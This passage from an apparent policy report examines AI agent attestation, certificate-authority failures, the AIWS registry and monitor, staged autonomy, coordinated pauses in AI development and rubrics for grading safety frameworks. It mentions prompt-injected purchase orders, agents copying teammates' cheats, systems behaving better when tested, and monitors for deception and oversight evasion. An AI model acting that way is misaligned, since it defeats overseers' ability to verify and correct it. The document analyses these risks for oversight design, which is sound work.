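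The 84% is an average over attacks that the researchers chose, so it isn't the chance of stopping a real attacker. Eight of the 14 attacks failed every time with all the checks on, and an attacker who knew this would use one of the other six. Hidden instructions are the most worrying for the hospital. If its agent reads a quotation with a hidden command to order ten times as many gloves, the order still comes from the right agent, with valid credentials and an approved model. Nguyen and Husain treat this as a separate problem. They say a request that combines private data looks just like legitimate work, so the software flags it for later review instead of blocking it.

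The simulation also left out the receiving organisation's check on the caller's agent, which the glove supplier needs. Its attestation check only confirmed that the receiver's own agent was running the approved model, tools and instructions. The software that Nguyen and Husain have released lets the receiver check both agents, but the published results don't come from that software.

### Evidence from the processor

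An attestation is only as reliable as the computer that produces it. If the hospital's server runs an unapproved model, whoever controls the server can make it report the approved one. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system cannot detect this.

Modern processors offer a partial solution called a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. The processor measures the software loaded there and signs the result. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for records based on such measurements. The confidential-computing firm OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governance of the format so that no single vendor controls it. The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads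 in ten weeks, but automated systems also download software, so the figure is weak evidence of how many organisations use the format.

*TRACE v0.1* (PyPI, 2026), a project page on a site for sharing Python software, includes a sample record for a payments agent. The record lists the agent's identity, the model's name and a hash of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the processor's measurement, the policy in force, a hash of the agent's three tool calls, and an outside verifier's verdict. A bank could check the whole record without contacting its issuer. The format was still a draft in June and supported certain Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware.

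The hash of the weights will often be hard to get, because a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have the weights. It can report the model's name but can't confirm what the developer is running. For most purchasing agents, the frontier developer would also have to attest to its own servers.

Even a perfect TRACE record shows only that a specified workload ran under recorded conditions, not that its decisions were correct, safe or legal (Mboizi, 2026, *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*). It also leaves out the model's reasoning. The agents that copied their teammates' cheats in Vaid's experiments could all have passed attestation, because they were running exactly the models and instructions Vaid had given them.

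In *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026), OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that people may not always be able to predict how agents reason, but they can restrict what agents may do and prove what the agents did. This is a good argument when someone can write the restriction down, as with a spending limit. It is weaker when permitted actions cause harm, as when forty hospitals order gloves early. OPAQUE also cites the Hugging Face break-in as a case where documented policies didn't prove which controls were in force. An attested record would help investigators if someone had switched a control off, but it would help less if the control was on and had an unnoticed gap.

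The approved list can go out of date too. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that is certified to write and test code, then adds a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. Its credentials remain valid under most existing schemes. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the full tool list in the certificate, so that adding a tool blocks the agent's access until a person reauthorises it. This is a practical way to enforce part of the AIWS rule that new capabilities void a rating. But the hash doesn't cover the agent's memories, so an agent that changes its behaviour by saving notes to itself would keep its certificate. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so the vendor could change the underlying code without changing the hash.

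### When an issuer is compromised

All these checks depend on the parties that sign the credentials. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites. *Black Tulip*, the report of the official investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed it had contained the damage. But it had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which attackers used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, until someone published the certificate on 28 August.

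The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had controlled all eight of the servers that issued certificates and had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar mostly kept on the same machines. A false certificate could also look identical to a genuine one in every respect that users' software checked. Nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, so honest websites lost theirs too, and DigiNotar went bankrupt.

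An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year. But according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the company had no antivirus protection and used weak administrator passwords. ENISA also blamed the design of web security. Browsers trusted about 600 authorities, any of which could issue a certificate for any website, so the system was only as secure as its weakest member. If each of 600 authorities had an independent 0.1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 45%.

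Nguyen and Husain propose letting each authority vouch only for its own organisation. In their tests, this rule stopped every attempt to use a certificate that one organisation's authority had issued in another's name. A thief who stole the hospital's signing key could impersonate the hospital's agents, but not those of the supplier's other customers. But every organisation must then protect its own authority, and a small hospital may not do this any better than DigiNotar did.

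TRACE concentrates the risk instead, because its records depend on a few chip makers. If someone stole the key that a manufacturer uses to vouch for its processors, records from all those processors would become doubtful, and customers would struggle to replace them quickly. ENISA raised a similar concern about Comodo, a certificate authority with about a quarter of the market that was attacked a few months before DigiNotar. Comodo was arguably too large to fail, because revoking trust in it would have disrupted websites worldwide.

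Better logs would at least make recovery easier. An operator can alter the logs it keeps about its own agents, so a proposal submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, calls for an independent party to hold the evidence. TRACE has a public registry that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. A similar registry might have helped DigiNotar tell which certificates were genuine, provided the intruder couldn't reach it.

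### Checking the gatekeeper

A marketplace that verifies agents' credentials also decides which agents to admit, and it could secretly favour those it has ties to. Kroehl's protocol is meant to let members check that the marketplace followed its published rules. MolTrust's service signs each decision on whether an agent may take an action, and anyone with the rules and the evidence can repeat the calculation. An excluded hospital could therefore show that the marketplace had misapplied a rule.

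Kroehl also proposes a network-wide signal that exists only when five conditions hold together. In the version planned for real use, these are:

- At least 31 days have passed since the operators published the data, and no qualified participant has objected.
- At least 101 organisations rely on the network, after filtering out suspected fakes.
- They fall into at least four independent clusters, judged by who endorses whom.
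- No organisation has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33%.

Requiring all five conditions makes the signal harder to fake, since someone who invents a hundred organisations must also make them look unconnected. But the conditions measure how widely and independently organisations have adopted the network, not whether a marketplace was right to exclude a particular hospital. Repeating a calculation also confirms only that the answer follows from the data. Some of the data are trust scores from a registry that one organisation runs, and if the scores are wrong, everyone who repeats the calculation gets the same wrong answer.

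The protocol is also largely untested. In June 2026, the registry had only dozens of agents, and MolTrust had not built some of the parts that the network-wide signal needs. Nobody has tested the defences against fake identities under a serious attack. Kroehl, who works for MolTrust, acknowledges these limits.

### The AIWS registry, passport and monitor

The designs described so far establish which agent is making a request and what it runs, but they don't assess whether the agent is trustworthy. The Boston Global Forum starts with that assessment and adds three ways to keep the result available and up to date.

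| | What it records | Who would run it | What triggers a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Capability Registry | Each frontier system's identity, capabilities, rating, past assessments, capability ceiling, capability changes and monitoring status | The AIWS Trust Order | New assessments or changes in the system |
| Trust Passport | A portable credential with the capability ceiling and the date of the last capability check | The Trust Order would recognise it across borders | It expires after 12 months, and the rating lapses upon any detected change in capability |
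| Trust Monitoring | A live score based on failures, overrides, attacks, complaints and automated tests | Part of the AIWS Trust Infrastructure, with no named operator | A score below a set threshold lowers the displayed tier and starts a reassessment |

Version 1.2 does not specify how a supplier would confirm that a passport is genuine or still valid. Attestation could help if the passport were a signed credential that included hashes of the assessed model, tools and instructions. The supplier could then check that the rating belonged to the version it was dealing with. The Forum also presents having the registry as the "single authoritative record" as an advantage. This is convenient, but an intruder who could edit the record could change the status of every system in it.

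The monitor is meant to detect when a system passes its capability ceiling, which a yearly assessment would probably miss. It checks for unexpected capabilities, signs of self-improvement, coordination between agents, deception, and attempts to get around oversight. If it detects any of these, it automatically triggers a reassessment.

False alarms could make this unworkable. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of days and that the days are independent. The chance that it stays silent through a 16-week assessment is

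0.99¹¹² ≈ 0.32,

or about one in three. On average, a false alarm would come every 100 days, whereas an assessment takes 112. If every alarm restarted the assessment, it would take an average of about 30 weeks to get through 16 weeks without one. Cutting the daily rate to 0.1% would raise the chance of silence to 89%, but a less sensitive monitor would probably also miss more real changes.

People who see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. When a New Zealand bank accidentally let its website's certificate expire, all but one of 300 users dismissed the security warning, according to ENISA.

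The Forum replies that the monitor only raises alarms and proposes actions, while people decide on serious responses such as suspension or public notice. This prevents the worst overreactions. But the monitor automatically lowers a system's displayed tier, which is a form of public notice if the vendor's customers watch the dashboard. It would be better for a person to review each alarm within a day or so, before the tier changes, with immediate suspension only for signs of severe danger.

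A capable system might also recognise when it is being measured and behave better at those times. The Forum therefore uses randomised, independent tests and treats gaming them as a violation of Standard 9. Random timing prevents a system from relying on a learned schedule, but the system may still be able to recognise a test by its content. Testers could make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real orders from previous months. They could also compare the agent's error rate on tests with its rate on a random sample of real orders that people have checked carefully. A much lower rate on the tests would be a warning sign, though it might only mean that the tests were too easy.

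### Staged autonomy and what approval rates hide

Monitoring can also determine how much freedom an agent gets. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) has four levels of freedom, named after jobs. Its author, Josh Woodruff, runs a company that sells help implementing it.

| Level | What the purchasing agent could do | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read stock levels and report shortages | 2 weeks |
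| Junior | Draft orders for a person to approve | 4 weeks |
| Senior | Place routine orders and notify staff afterwards | 8 weeks |
| Principal | Run purchasing within set limits and refer unusual cases to staff | No further promotion |

For each promotion, the agent must pass five gates covering its performance, security, business value, incident record, and approval by named managers. Any significant incident at the highest level causes automatic demotion.

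Starting agents with little autonomy is sensible because it limits the damage from early mistakes. But an agent could reach the top level after only 14 weeks, which is too short to reveal rare failures. An agent that causes a critical incident every six months on average has about a 74% chance of completing its eight weeks as a Senior without one.

The performance requirement for promotion from Junior has a more basic problem. Woodruff describes it in one place as accuracy above 95% and in another as staff accepting more than 95% of the agent's recommendations, and these can differ a lot. Suppose 10% of the agent's draft orders are wrong. Careful staff reject all of them, so the acceptance rate is 90% and the agent stays a Junior. Staff who notice only 40% of the errors accept 96% of the drafts, so the agent meets the performance requirement for placing orders by itself. The least attentive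 departments would therefore promote their agents most easily. Woodruff lists "approval fatigue" among the main risks at this level. The security tests and managers' approval provide some protection, but managers will probably base their decision on the acceptance rate.

A low override rate in the AIWS monitor is ambiguous for the same reason, though the Forum would combine it with other signals, such as complaints and automated accuracy tests. Suppose staff at two hospitals each override 2% of their agent's orders, and override only wrong ones. At one hospital, 2% of orders are wrong and staff catch them all. At the other, 10% are wrong and staff catch a fifth of them, so 8% of orders go out with an error.

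Planting errors, as auditors could do with judges and engineers, would distinguish the two hospitals and give an estimate of how often each agent is wrong:

error rate ≈ override rate ÷ share of planted errors caught.

If staff at the second hospital catch 20% of the planted errors, the estimate is 2% ÷ 20% = 10%, which is correct. The method works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones. If the planted errors are easier to notice, staff will catch a larger share of them and the agent will seem more accurate than it is.

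## Pausing development when verification falls behind

Monitoring may reveal that an AI system can do more than anyone has verified, but lowering its rating doesn't stop the developer from training a stronger one. A **pause** is a temporary halt to specified kinds of AI development or use until good evidence justifies continuing. Under the AIWS Pace Principle, capability should grow no faster than people can verify it, so developers who don't slow down in time will have to pause.

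A company that pauses by itself can resume whenever it likes. In a coordinated pause, several developers agree to stop under the same conditions, so each needs to know that the others have stopped. In a legal halt, a government orders developers to stop whether or not they agree, but only within its jurisdiction. "Pacing" is a weaker idea, which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as taking enough time to make models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, rather than halting training.

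### What a pause has to specify

People can easily agree that developers should pause "if necessary" while imagining quite different pauses. A workable plan answers five questions in advance:

1. **Trigger:** what observable event starts the pause?
2. **Scope:** does it cover training, research, internal use, release to customers, or all of these?
3. **Decision:** who determines that the trigger has occurred?
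4. **Compliance:** how can others check that a developer has stopped?
5. **Resumption:** what evidence ends the pause?

Suppose three developers agree to pause if any of their models can copy itself to another company's computers. During a pause, the developers would stop every training run that uses more than 10,000 chips but continue to serve customers. A panel of five outside evaluators would decide by majority vote whether a model had this ability, and inspectors would compare each company's chip use with its training records. Training could resume after two independent teams had tried and failed to make the repaired models copy themselves. Even people who objected to these terms could tell whether a developer had broken them.

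The hardest question is when development should resume. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. A pause might therefore never end if developers had to prove that all future models would be safe. Letting them simply declare themselves ready would end it as soon as competition became uncomfortable. A reasonable compromise is to require evidence that the problem that triggered the pause has been fixed, although other problems may remain.

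### Why verification changes the incentive to pause

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that developers should have a way to slow or pause development if AI systems improve themselves faster than society can manage. It also warned that slowing down unilaterally could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports. A company could pause by itself immediately, but Anthropic says this would mainly "change who the front-runner is", in a passage quoted in *What's Happening Now*.

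Anthropic therefore set conditions, mainly that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). According to EM360Tech, there would also have to be clear rules for when the pause begins and ends, and for who checks compliance. These conditions cover most of the five questions, but they only describe what an agreement would need. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society, still had to work out the answers with others.

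Many people in the industry agree that the means to pause development are missing. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown.

A simple model shows why checking compliance matters. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B, on an arbitrary scale.

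| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused.

Now suppose they agree to pause, and inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a developer that secretly continues. If they catch one, the other developer immediately resumes, and both get 1. When B pauses honestly, A gets 3 from doing the same, while cheating gives A an average of

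4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Cheating is worse for a developer than pausing if *p*, the probability that inspectors detect the cheating, is more than one-third, so the inspectors don't have to be perfect. They also don't have to punish anyone, because the cheater loses its advantage once the other developer resumes.

However, A still does better by continuing if it is sure B will cheat. Verification also reduces how much A has to trust B. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause. If they catch 90%, a likelihood of about 6% is enough.

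The detection rate needed to make cheating unprofitable depends on the payoffs. If secretly getting ahead were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 78% of cheating. The model also assumes that inspectors catch cheating before the cheater gains anything. A developer caught after six months of secret training would keep much of its lead, so inspections have to be fast as well as accurate.

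### The Trusted Pause Protocol

Under the Trusted Pause Protocol in version 1.2 of the Boston Global Forum's standards, "trusted partners" may coordinate a temporary halt, but the protocol does not answer most of the five questions.

| Question | What the protocol provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A system threatens to pass its capability ceiling in an uncontrolled way or to defeat its safeguards; monitoring can also prompt a pause "where warranted" | A threshold for either |
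| Scope | The "scaling or deployment of frontier systems" | Whether research and internal use stop, and whether all partners' systems are included |
| Decision | People decide, not the monitoring software | Which people, and by what vote |
| Compliance | Nothing specific | Inspections or records of computing use |
| Resumption | The halt lasts "pending verification" | The standard of evidence and who judges it |

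The AIWS monitor couldn't verify that developers were complying with a pause, because it collects data only from systems in operation. A developer that had promised to stop training could start a new run on separate computers, and the monitor would collect no data on it until the new model was in use.

Participation is voluntary, and the Boston Global Forum relies on the value of "trusted standing" and the damage to a developer's reputation if it acts alone. This could work in principle, because a loss of reputation worth more than one point in the payoff table would make continuing worse than pausing when the other developer pauses. But a developer loses its reputation only if somebody finds out that it continued, so reputation can't replace inspection. Developers also need trusted standing to lose, and no system appears to have an AIWS rating yet.

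The Forum claims that the AIWS Trust Order can convene a pause "where no single developer or government can" because it is neutral and belongs to no nation. This argument has some merit, since a company that proposes a pause may be trying to slow its rivals, and no government has authority over both American and Chinese developers. An outside body could hold confidential evidence from all the developers and announce when the trigger had occurred, so no company would have to accuse a competitor.

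But a convener is neutral enough only if the participants think it is. In March, the Boston Global Forum (2026) introduced its architecture as a framework for "democratic AI governance", which a Chinese developer might reasonably consider partisan. Its network also honours Anthropic's Amodei as one of its "AI Pioneers" (Boston Global Forum, *When a Nation Restricts a Model*). The award doesn't show that the Forum would favour Anthropic, but OpenAI might prefer a convener that hadn't honoured someone from its main rival.

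Checking compliance and getting legal permission to coordinate are harder than arranging the meeting. The Forum can't enter a data centre to see whether a developer is cheating, and it can't exempt companies from competition law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Governments can also act without anyone's consent. The Boston Global Forum's *The Rise of Trust in the AI Age* reports that in mid-June the United States suspended foreign access to its most advanced models on national-security grounds. That measure restricted access and didn't halt development, but it had legal force, which the Forum's protocol lacks.

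A neutral convener could therefore help governments and companies run a pause, but it can't act in their place. The Forum would contribute more by drafting the missing terms and asking developers to sign them before an emergency.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

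This was a narrow pause by one company. Anthropic chose the trigger and the scope, and it decides when to resume. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The embedded evaluators who have begun working at the company could confirm that the run hasn't started. Judging whether the company is ready to resume would be harder without a published standard.

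Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. In its model, delaying Anthropic's pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or at most half a day for each week of delay. Lifland thinks the median is slightly too low. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it has learned when pretraining starts.

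That estimate is a good argument against the idea that the delay gives society time to prepare, but it is less relevant to the delay's stated purpose. If thieves could steal the new model's weights in November but not in January, the six-week delay was useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive hardly any later than they would have without it.

Anthropic also announced an experiment that should have a larger effect. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Because the wait applies to every such model, the delays add up:

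| Measure | Estimated delay | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones | Lifland |
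| 60-day wait for each model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. They explain that the delay is this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimate agrees with Lifland's, but this isn't independent confirmation because both used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large.

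If the estimates are roughly right, none of these measures comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is less dismissive and sees the 14-day wait as useful practice.

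Amodei's November essay also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", five months after Anthropic said the world should have the option. The two positions are compatible if the option is for emergencies, and Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But if pausing is infeasible now, it won't be available in an emergency unless somebody makes it feasible first.

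### Outsiders, hidden training and the cost of waiting

A developer that hasn't joined a pause could use it to catch up, as heise online's *Skynet scenario* notes in its account of Anthropic's proposal. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A purely American pause could therefore last several months before the United States lost its lead, which is long enough to repair a known fault but not to solve alignment. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports. Which of them is right depends mainly on how long safety research will take, which nobody knows.

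Participants could also cheat, so a pause between rivals would need audits at AAL-3, the second-highest assurance level, or above. Even then, auditors could miss smaller experiments. Large training runs are the easiest activity to check, but halting them while research continues may achieve little. Lifland favours limiting the computing power companies spend on AI research. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from serving customers, and both can run on the same chips.

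Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would provide some of the checking. Under the plan, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), independent experts could check whether developers are managing the risks, and developers would be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. People would also have to be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. These checks could help show when a pause is needed, but the announced plan doesn't limit training, so inspectors wouldn't check whether anyone had paused it.

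Even a pause that everyone obeys would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a year's pause delayed treatments that would save 100,000 lives a year, 100,000 people would die who could have been saved. The pause would save as many lives, on average, if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed a billion people by 0.01 percentage points. This supports a pause that developers use to reduce such a risk, but not one they waste. A pause would also do less harm if people could keep using existing models, since Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if AI's capabilities stay at their mid-2026 level.

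Market leaders may benefit from a pause that keeps every company in its current position. Anthropic made its June proposal days after confidentially filing to go public, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that sceptics can read such warnings as business strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by trying to lead so that it can set an example on safety, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race. Anthropic's argument could be correct whatever its motives, but those motives are a good reason not to let it write the rules.

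Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), says that a leading company that wants a slowdown should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard, who opposes slowing down, argues that the frontier then couldn't advance, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. Still, a leader's call for a slowdown would be more credible if it stopped using its best model for frontier research, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step in that direction. A coordinated pause could similarly stop only developers above a set level of capability and let others catch up to it. The leaders would gain less from the pause, but more companies would be at the frontier when it ended, and inspectors would have to watch them all.

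## Criteria for assessing a trust framework

A hospital that wants its AI vendors to hold a certificate has to choose which one, and a government that wants outside audits has to choose a standard for the auditors to use. Framework developers each recommend their own, so anyone choosing between frameworks needs criteria that make sense to people who didn't write any of them.

### The Forum's comparison with four other frameworks

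In its March white paper, the Boston Global Forum compares AIWS with the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. This is a condensed version of its table:

| Dimension | EU AI Act | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | UNESCO | AIWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three connected layers | Partial | Standards only | Standards only | Principles only | Standards, infrastructure, order |
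| Trust score for a system | Risk classes only | No | No | No | Rating from 0 to 100 |
| Trust index for an institution | No | No | No | No | Four-part index |
| National index linked to cooperation | No | No | No | No | Five-part index |
| Trust in civic information | In a separate law | No | No | Partial | 20% of the national index |
| Voluntary enforcement | Mandatory by law | None | Certification only | None | Incentives, publicity, penalties, mutual accountability |
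| Credential valid across borders | No | No | Limited | No | Trust Passport |
| Reward for improvement | No | No | No | No | 15% of the institutional index |
| Human-in-Command | Oversight required | Oversight required | Oversight required | Partial | Decisions that people may not delegate |
| Emergency protocol | No | No | No | No | Triggers, escalation, recovery |
| Phased entry for emerging economies | No | No | No | Partial | Dedicated track |
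| Culture and humanity | No | No | No | No | Film Park and Films for Humanity |

AIWS gets full credit on all twelve dimensions, which is to be expected because most of them describe AIWS itself. Five concern its own scores or parts of those scores. The last is whether a framework has a cultural layer, and the AIWS layer consists of the Forum's film projects.

The Forum's table has no row for legal force, which appears only in the EU's entry under "voluntary enforcement", where being mandatory looks like a shortcoming. The table also leaves out adoption and validated test methods. A table with only those three rows would be just as one-sided, and would put AIWS, which is voluntary and untried, at or near the bottom.

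Some of the Forum's criteria would be useful to a neutral buyer. For example, a supplier with customers in ten countries would like one credential that all of them accept, and a hospital in a country with few trained auditors would want to know whether it can join in stages.

The Forum says it isn't trying to replace the other four frameworks. It offers an "interoperable layer above and across them", which could, for example, count compliance with the EU AI Act as evidence towards a rating. This is a fair answer to the charge that it competes with them, but it makes the table less relevant. The value of an added layer is what a hospital would learn from an AIWS rating beyond what it already knew from the vendor's EU paperwork and ISO certificate, and the table doesn't show this. The Forum's claim to be the first to integrate all these elements doesn't show it either, since almost any framework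 is the first to combine its own features.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues were more careful when they compared ten instruments. They fixed their dimensions in advance, took them partly from ISO/IEC's vocabulary and research on audits, and didn't score their own proposal. But two of the dimensions, real-world impact and market signalling, are what they want a new certificate to provide. None of the ten instruments is rated "strong" on impact, and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label, is rated "strong" on signalling. Only UNESCO's instrument is rated "strong" on legitimacy, because its assessment method involves the people a system affects. The Forum calls its architecture democratic, but its comparison table has no row for whether affected people are involved.

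### How outsiders grade AI companies

Several groups have written rubrics for grading AI developers and their safety policies. These rubrics don't assess trust frameworks, but they show how to turn a vague quality into something a reader can check.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed early criteria for assessing safety frameworks, which are companies' own policies for keeping the risks of their frontier models acceptable. At the time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs, and another 13 companies had said they would. The rubric has seven criteria, 21 indicators that make them more concrete, and grades from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung didn't grade any companies, but they expected that regulators might one day have to judge these policies. This has partly happened. California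 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must submit one to the EU's AI Office.

The non-profit SaferAI has made a far more detailed assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, which it could express as a number of deaths from a biological attack. Companies receive a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may").

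The totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%. This "peer ceiling" shows how much companies could improve by adopting practices that others already use. For risk analysis the ceiling was only 28%, so companies have little to copy from one another in that area.

SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third with 24%. This is a conflict of interest, but SaferAI discloses it and publishes a quotation and reasons for each of its 780 scores, so readers can check whether it favoured G42.

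The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their written policies. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from benchmark results to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged the grades. One indicator is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with a policy as well as for being careless.

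The table compares five companies that both organisations graded. The overall scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and the earlier ones come from the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Safety policy, SaferAI 2025 | Safety policy, Index 2026 | Index overall, July 2025 | Index overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 2.64 | 2.66 (C+) |
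| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 1.76 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 1.06 | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 16% | D | 1.23 | 0.65 (F) |

The Index and SaferAI both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest and xAI lowest of the five companies. Both also criticize companies for setting vague thresholds, submitting to little independent auditing, and not making clear who can stop a release. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety policy.

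The assessments rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, whereas Google DeepMind relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They add that other raters also consider research and documents about particular models. This explains the difference in overall rankings, but not why the Index's reviewers, using SaferAI's indicators, also placed Google DeepMind higher on safety policy alone. Either the two groups of reviewers read similar passages differently, or the companies' revisions between the assessments changed the order. SaferAI updated its own ranking in July 2026, so its scores may also have changed.

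A one-point gap between two companies means little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so three such judgments could reverse their order.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all received higher overall grades in July 2026 than a year before, yet the reviewers criticised all four for weakening or dropping pledges to pause. This retreat matters more than the higher grades, and Axios put it in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Someone who followed only the overall grades would have thought the companies were improving slightly.

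### Nine questions to ask about a framework

The following criteria draw on these rubrics and on past failures of assurance, such as the false audit reports in Gujarat and the TRUSTe seals on untrustworthy websites. A reader can answer the questions in the middle column from a framework's text. The last column requires evidence of what people have done with the framework.

| Criterion | Question about the text | Question about its use |
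|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems, risks and stages of development does it cover, and does it include use inside the company? | Do assessors see the riskiest systems, or only those the company puts forward? |
| Testable requirements | Could two strangers check the same system and agree on whether it passes? | How often do assessors agree? |
| Independence of the assessor | Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the assessor? | How often do assessors fail a client? |
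| Depth of access | What must the company show, and what happens if it refuses? | What did the assessors see? |
| Validity after change | Which changes end an approval, and how soon? | Have approvals lapsed when systems changed? |
| Groups of agents | Must someone test the agents together, and does the result count? | Has anyone tested the groups now in use? |
| Consequences of failure | What does a failing company lose, and who decides? | Has any company lost it? |
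| Legitimacy of the rule-maker | Who can change the rules, and must they answer the people affected? | Whose objections have changed a rule? |
| Evidence that it works | What result would show that it has failed, and who would publish that? | Do approved systems do better than similar ones without approval? |

A framework fails on a question in the middle column if no passage in it answers that question. Often a framework will answer only in part. AIWS Standard 12, for example, requires assessors to consider groups of agents but gives them no test.

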